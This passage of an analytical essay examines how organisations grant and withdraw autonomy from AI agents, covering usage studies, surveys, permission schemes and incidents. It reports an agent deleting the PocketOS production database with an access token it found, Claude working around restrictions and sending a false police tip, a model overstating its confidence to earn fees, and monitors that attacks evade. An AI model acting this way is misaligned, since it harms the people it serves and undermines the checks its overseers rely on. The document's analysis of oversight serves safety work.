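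*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested a language model in a reputation game of this kind. The model earned a fee each time a user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded. Before each task, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, and it then reported high or low confidence to the user. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The theory had predicted dishonesty, because always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium of the game. But the model underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its own reputation was, and it bluffed less than the theory predicted when bluffing was safe.

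This result shows that a language model will distort its reports when it has an incentive to, but the researchers supplied that incentive. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on user feedback could unintentionally create a similar one. A shop that rewards its agent for high customer ratings should take the result seriously, and no shop should rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide how much autonomy to give it.

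The models fit the shop's customers much better, because organised fraudsters have aims, patience and memory. They can submit small honest claims for months, learn what the agent accepts, and wait for the limit to rise. The agent's clean record is then partly a result of their planning, and Watson's advice on pace applies even if the agent has no aims.

Most agents that fail at a higher level of autonomy will probably fail because the work is harder. Expanding autonomy in small steps doesn't show early which agents will fail, but it does limit the harm when they do.

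### Audits, small steps and fixed limits

Random audits of real work can detect an agent that performs well only under review. The shop can let the agent pay some refunds alone and check a random sample the next day. If neither the agent nor the customers can tell which refunds an employee will check, the sample shows how the agent behaves at the new level of autonomy. In the example where doubt stayed at 18%, about 360 audited refunds with no errors found would reduce it to 5%. That takes less than two weeks at 200 audits a week, or twice as long if auditors catch only half of all errors.

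A uniform sample contains few of the tasks that matter most. If 1% of refunds are large, auditing a fifth of the week's work covers only about two of them. The shop should audit every large refund and sample the rest.

Raising the limit in small steps makes each record more relevant to the next decision, because an agent that can pay $50 already does nearly the same work as one that can pay $55. But small steps take longer, because the shop needs new evidence at every step. Going from $50 to $500 takes four steps if the limit doubles each time and 25 if it rises by 10%. Small steps are therefore most worthwhile where the tasks change most or an error would do the most harm.

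Neither method protects the shop from a rare, unforeseen disaster. For that, it needs limits that stay in place however good an agent's record is. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies", which are actions that the automatic check is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. *Intelligent AI Delegation* instead describes capping transaction values for agents with low trust and letting agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. Under that arrangement, Sobel's enemy would wait until a good reputation had removed the cap before doing harm.

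A fixed limit can make the record more informative. Suppose the shop announces that refunds above $50 will always need an employee's approval. The enemy then gains nothing by waiting for a $5,000 refund, so its best move is to steal $50 straight away, and a clean record of small refunds becomes evidence that the agent is not this kind of enemy. If there are ten large refunds a week, reviewing them costs the shop $20 a week.

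## How organisations have expanded and withdrawn autonomy so far

Organisations seldom publish the error rate at which an agent would gain or lose autonomy. In the best-documented cases, people extended autonomy gradually as they got used to an agent, and withdrew it after something went visibly wrong. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 contain written rules for both decisions, but most of the numbers in those rules are unexplained.

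### What experienced users do

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with its models. Users of Claude Code with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

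The two increases are compatible because someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has switched approval off can only interrupt. Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of near misses. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone.

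The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't show that the typical user doubled the autonomy they gave, because people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to match a preference they already had.

Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks fail more often, people should be more involved in them, according to the refund shop's cost calculation. They were probably less involved because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

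The agent made up for some of this by stopping itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence:

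- Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that something other than ability had been holding them back.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
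- METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes.

The last comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. A 50% success rate is also far below what most unreviewed work requires. The refund agent, for example, has to get 99.8% of its tasks right before autonomy is worthwhile. A programming agent that fails half the time can still be useful if automatic tests catch the failures.

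The longest turns are also unusual, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled in a month and the new users used the agent differently. All the data come from one provider, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls even outside Claude Code. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 covers more users but the same programming product.

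Showing that people grant too little autonomy would require knowing how often unreviewed work contains errors and how much harm those errors do. The study has only rough proxies for the harm. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible and that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A low share of irreversible actions is a reason to grant autonomy faster, because people can repair most mistakes. But 0.8% of the nearly one million calls in the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the estimates rely on Claude's own classifications.

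### A grant by default

Providers can also give users' agents more autonomy without the users asking for it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

Many users had already gone further. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

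Anthropic justified the change by comparing the automatic check with human reviewers, so it did not need to show that the agent was reliable enough to work unchecked. In the experiment described earlier, the automatic check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. This comparison is a sensible basis for granting more autonomy, because what matters is how many errors get past the reviewer.

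The evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their care, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with new examples of attacks. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

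In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The first limit responds to a sudden burst of trouble, and the second adds up weaker evidence over time. Unlike the CUSUM score, the session count doesn't fall when the agent behaves well. If the check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, a faultless agent would reach twenty blocks after about 2,000 actions on average. Agents would therefore tend to lose their autonomy by chance in very long sessions, although auto mode is meant to allow long sessions. Anthropic gives no reason for choosing three and twenty.

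### Did companies become more cautious in August 2026?

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat seem to show companies moving the other way. VentureBeat asks organisations whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or are preparing to within a year.

| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Allow unreviewed changes or are preparing to |
|---|---|---|
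| June | 157 | about 67% |
| July | 108 | 75% |
| August | 140 | 56% |

The June figure comes from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the July sample size comes from a summary by Renascence. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the fall to 56%.

The August percentage excludes organisations without autonomous agents, so it is based on about 118 answers. If a similar share of respondents had agents in the other months, the fall from July is 19 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall from June is only about 11 points, with a margin of about 12, so it could be due to chance. The apparent trend therefore depends on July, which may have been unusually high.

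These margins are also valid only for random samples, but each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The share who said they used OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. A real change that large in one month is hard to believe, which suggests that the groups differed.

The change in respondents that Plumb considers does not explain the fall. The share who made the final decision on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, but these decision-makers were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among them, the share willing to allow such changes also fell, from 88% to 61%.

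Even if the fall is real, it does not show that any agent lost autonomy. The 56% consists of 32% who already allow unreviewed changes and 24% who are preparing to, and a company can leave the second group just by dropping its plans. The clearest change was in the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, which rose from 20% to 42%.

Companies had reasons for caution. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said at least one agent had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers could see. The figure was about 50% in June and July, although the surveys may not have counted exactly the same organisations. However, only 30% expected human review to grow more than any other part of their reliability budget, about the same as in July. A company that keeps more approvals without adding reviewers risks its reviewers paying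 less attention, as described earlier.

The surveys are compatible with Anthropic's usage study, because a developer can let an agent write code alone all afternoon while the company still requires a person to approve the code before it goes live.

Some organisations would also struggle to withdraw autonomy after deciding to. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of those surveyed could not stop such spending in real time. For them, the time needed to act on an alarm adds to the delay in detecting the problem. In a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a need for better controls (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

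### PocketOS: a permission nobody meant to grant

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Aquino (2026) describes the incident in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, using interviews and a public post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

The agent, built by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation on the company's account with its hosting provider, including deletion, and the provider required no confirmation. The volume's name was the same in the test and production environments. The agent deleted the database and its backup in nine seconds,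 and Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but what it could actually do depended on the token it found, which allowed far more than anyone had intended. An alarm based on the agent's record would not have helped, because the first bad action did all the damage. A shop in this position needs a limit on the payment account itself.

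### Anthropic's own evaluations

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

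In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". For comparison, a refund agent left unchecked in the bad state for two months would cost the shop about $26,000.

The suspension covered every internal evaluation, including those with no known incident. A broad withdrawal makes sense when an organisation has just learned that its monitoring can miss an incident for two months, because a clean record under that monitoring is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Suspending evaluations is also less disruptive than suspending an agent that serves a shop's waiting customers, because researchers can run many tests on simulated websites.

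### Cruise and California's permits

California grants autonomy to driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

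On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise disputed that account.

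California's Department of Motor Vehicles first asked Cruise to halve its robotaxi fleet, which cut the expected number of accidents but left the company's permits in place. It later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, returning the company to an earlier stage in which it could test only with safety drivers. State rules already listed grounds for suspension, including unreasonable risk to the public, but set no accident rate that would trigger one. The department told Cruise what steps would lead to reinstatement but set no date. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

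The case also shows a weakness in relying on the operator's own reports. The operator has the most to lose from a bad record, so it has a motive to leave out anything that would trigger a withdrawal.

### Utah's quota for prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, with the threshold for giving it more autonomy set in advance. Under the announced terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew drugs in that class without prior review.

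A run of 250 renewals without a serious error would put the error rate below 1.2% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That bound alone would justify ending review only if a serious error cost less than about 80 times as much as a doctor's check. Software that made a serious error on 1 renewal in 200 would still have a 29% chance of completing all 250 without one. The state may have good reasons to expect a much lower rate, since a doctor has already prescribed the drugs being renewed, but then the decision to grant autonomy depends more on those reasons than on the 250-renewal quota.

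Counting separately for each class is a strength of the design because a good record on one kind of drug does not automatically lead to autonomy on another.

### What set off the withdrawals

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Rule for restoring autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A deleted database | Damage complete in nine seconds | None known |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | About two months for the police tip | None known |
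| Cruise | An injured pedestrian and a dispute over disclosure | 22 days | Steps set out at the time of suspension |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session | None | The next session starts in auto mode again |

Only the last case has a monitored threshold. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code in spring 2026 also followed user complaints. If an organisation waits for a visible incident, how long a decline goes undetected depends on luck, because the agent may do ordinary damage for weeks before it does something that people notice.

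Organisations probably wait for an incident before withdrawing autonomy less often than these cases suggest. An incident with a victim or a deleted database is much more likely to become public than a company's decision to return an agent to review after an alarm.

The lack of rules for restoration matters more, because it can leave an organisation with no way to decide when to end a suspension. Auto mode, by contrast, restores autonomy in the next session without any new evidence. That is reasonable if the problem was confined to one task, but not if the model itself has become less reliable.

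### AWS's tiers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a fuller set of rules in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–40 | Read and list only |
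| 2 | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| 3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| 4 | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts in tier 1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier throughout a 50-action window. It moves down when its score falls to the bottom of its current tier. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or the system detects an attempt to hijack it.

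The 5-point gap is a form of hysteresis, but AWS does not derive it from the cost of switching. The window is also far too short to catch rare errors reliably. Each score covers 50 actions, so 50 scores in a row cover at most 99 actions. A refund agent in the bad state has a 61% chance of handling 99 tasks without a serious error. If the chance of the bad state starts at 50%, 99 tasks without a serious error would lower it only to 40%.

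Averaging creates a larger problem, because high scores on other measures can offset low accuracy. If an agent scores 100 on everything except accuracy, its total is 75 plus a quarter of its accuracy score. It can enter the top tier with an accuracy of 84 and stay there until its accuracy falls to 64. If accuracy means the percentage of tasks done correctly, the agent could get 35% of its refunds wrong and keep full access. In practice, so many errors would probably lower its other scores too. The safety floor would catch some of them, but a wrong refund made with a permitted tool might not count as a safety failure.

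Other parts of the design are better suited to an agent that changes. The system mixes test cases with known answers into live traffic, which could reveal that the supplier has changed the model without notice. When the safety score falls below its minimum, the system reduces the agent's permissions and restores the last stable version. The score also cannot exceed the percentage of the agent's proposed actions that staff approve, so if they reject 30%, it is capped at 70. But if reviewers approved 97% of actions out of habit, the cap would be 97, however many errors they missed.

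AWS offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template. It gives no reason for the numbers and reports no results from deployed agents.

### SAFEFLOW's trust score

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, propose a more statistical rule. Their system controls which information an agent may see and act on. If every operation counts equally, an agent's trust score is

(1 + operations without a violation) / (2 + all operations),

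calculated over its last 100 operations. This is the average of a Bayesian estimate that begins with a flat prior. If the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98, the agent may move up one level. Moving up two or more levels requires a longer window of 150, 200 or more operations. A single violation immediately moves the agent down far enough to lose access to the kind of information it mishandled.

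With one violation in 100 operations, the score is 100/102, or 0.9804, which is still high enough for promotion. An agent could therefore lose a level and immediately qualify to regain it. A refund agent in the bad state has a 91% chance of making at most one serious error in 100 tasks.

The longer window does not help the refund shop. The same threshold allows three violations in 200 operations, and the bad agent stays within that limit 98% of the time. Because the threshold allows an error rate of nearly 2%, more data only makes it clearer that the bad agent's rate is lower. Longer windows do help to exclude worse agents. An agent that errs on 5% of its tasks passes about 4% of the time with 100 operations and 1% with 200. Setting the standard at the shop's break-even rate would require a threshold of 0.998, which takes 499 clean tasks to reach.

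In the full version, operations on sensitive information count for more, which partly prevents agents from building a reputation on easy work. If each operation carried less than about half the full weight, 100 clean ones would leave the score below 0.98, so an agent that had handled only trivial data could not move up after 100 operations.

Li and colleagues tested their system on 332 scenarios involving deceptive content and 25 in which several agents competed for shared resources. These scenarios test the system's defences and coordination, but do not show that 0.98 or 100 is a good choice for promotion.

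### Evidence gates for coding agents

Some rules set an agent's autonomy by how well it supports its claims. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) defines five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. An agent may edit without step-by-step approval only if it backs each claim of finished work with an independent check or flags the claim as unverified. To coordinate several agents, it would need proof for at least 95% of these claims. The agent automatically moves to a lower level if a model update or new evidence pushes a measure past its threshold.

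In a study of 45 sessions by one developer, an estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Only 42% of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing had any proof. These agents were therefore far below the 95% standard, although unverified work may still be correct.

The measurements vary with the version of the software used to detect checks. The first version put the unverified share at 42%, while the fourth put it at 25% because it detected more of the ways in which agents test their work. An agent could therefore gain or lose a level under such a rule without changing. The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S have not yet built the part that would enforce the levels.

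### Separate levels for separate skills

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) sets an agent's autonomy separately for each skill. A sales agent might assess new leads alone but only draft contract terms, not send them. Each skill has one of four levels: the agent drafts without acting, acts after approval, acts while people check a sample of its work, or acts freely with later audits. The third level provides the random audits recommended earlier.

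In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, only a person can raise a skill's level of autonomy. A simple program, separate from the AI, may lower it after a severe decline, and every change leaves a signed record. Larsen and Moghaddam do not say how an agent's results should otherwise affect its level, so the scheme has no rule for when to grant more autonomy.

They do plan for withdrawal. Before a company extends the scheme to a second department, the first must pass a drill in which it withdraws autonomy and returns to its old tools the same day. Companies that cannot stop an agent's spending in real time would have discovered that problem in such a drill. The proposed main measure of a trial's success, however, is time to full autonomy, checked against how often performance declines or the company has to reverse a change. Teams judged on speed have a reason to shorten the trial after a good start.

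### How well tested the rules are

| Scheme | Stated numbers | Reason given for the numbers | Tested on agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | None | In use, but no published test of these limits |
| AWS | Tier boundaries, 50-action window, 5-point gap | None | No published results |
| SAFEFLOW | Trust score above 0.98, for example, over 100 operations | Statistical model, but no reason for the threshold | Test scenarios only |
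| Soei | 95% of claims proved, for one level | Baselines from one developer's sessions | Measured but not enforced |
| Agentic Company OS | None | Not applicable | No |

None of these schemes derives its threshold from how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes. The most direct test of promotion and demotion was a simulation of TRAP, the two-speed rule discussed earlier, and it involved no AI agents.

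A company can test a rule on its own past records before relying on it. It would replay the agent's old tasks, add drops in reliability of known size, and count how many tasks go by before the rule responds and how often a good agent loses autonomy. The records need not take up much space. Khan and Kumar K S's record of five months of one developer's agent use took up 15 megabytes, and replaying it twice gave identical results. The refund shop could run a replay with a 35% error rate to check quickly whether AWS's averaging problem occurs in practice.
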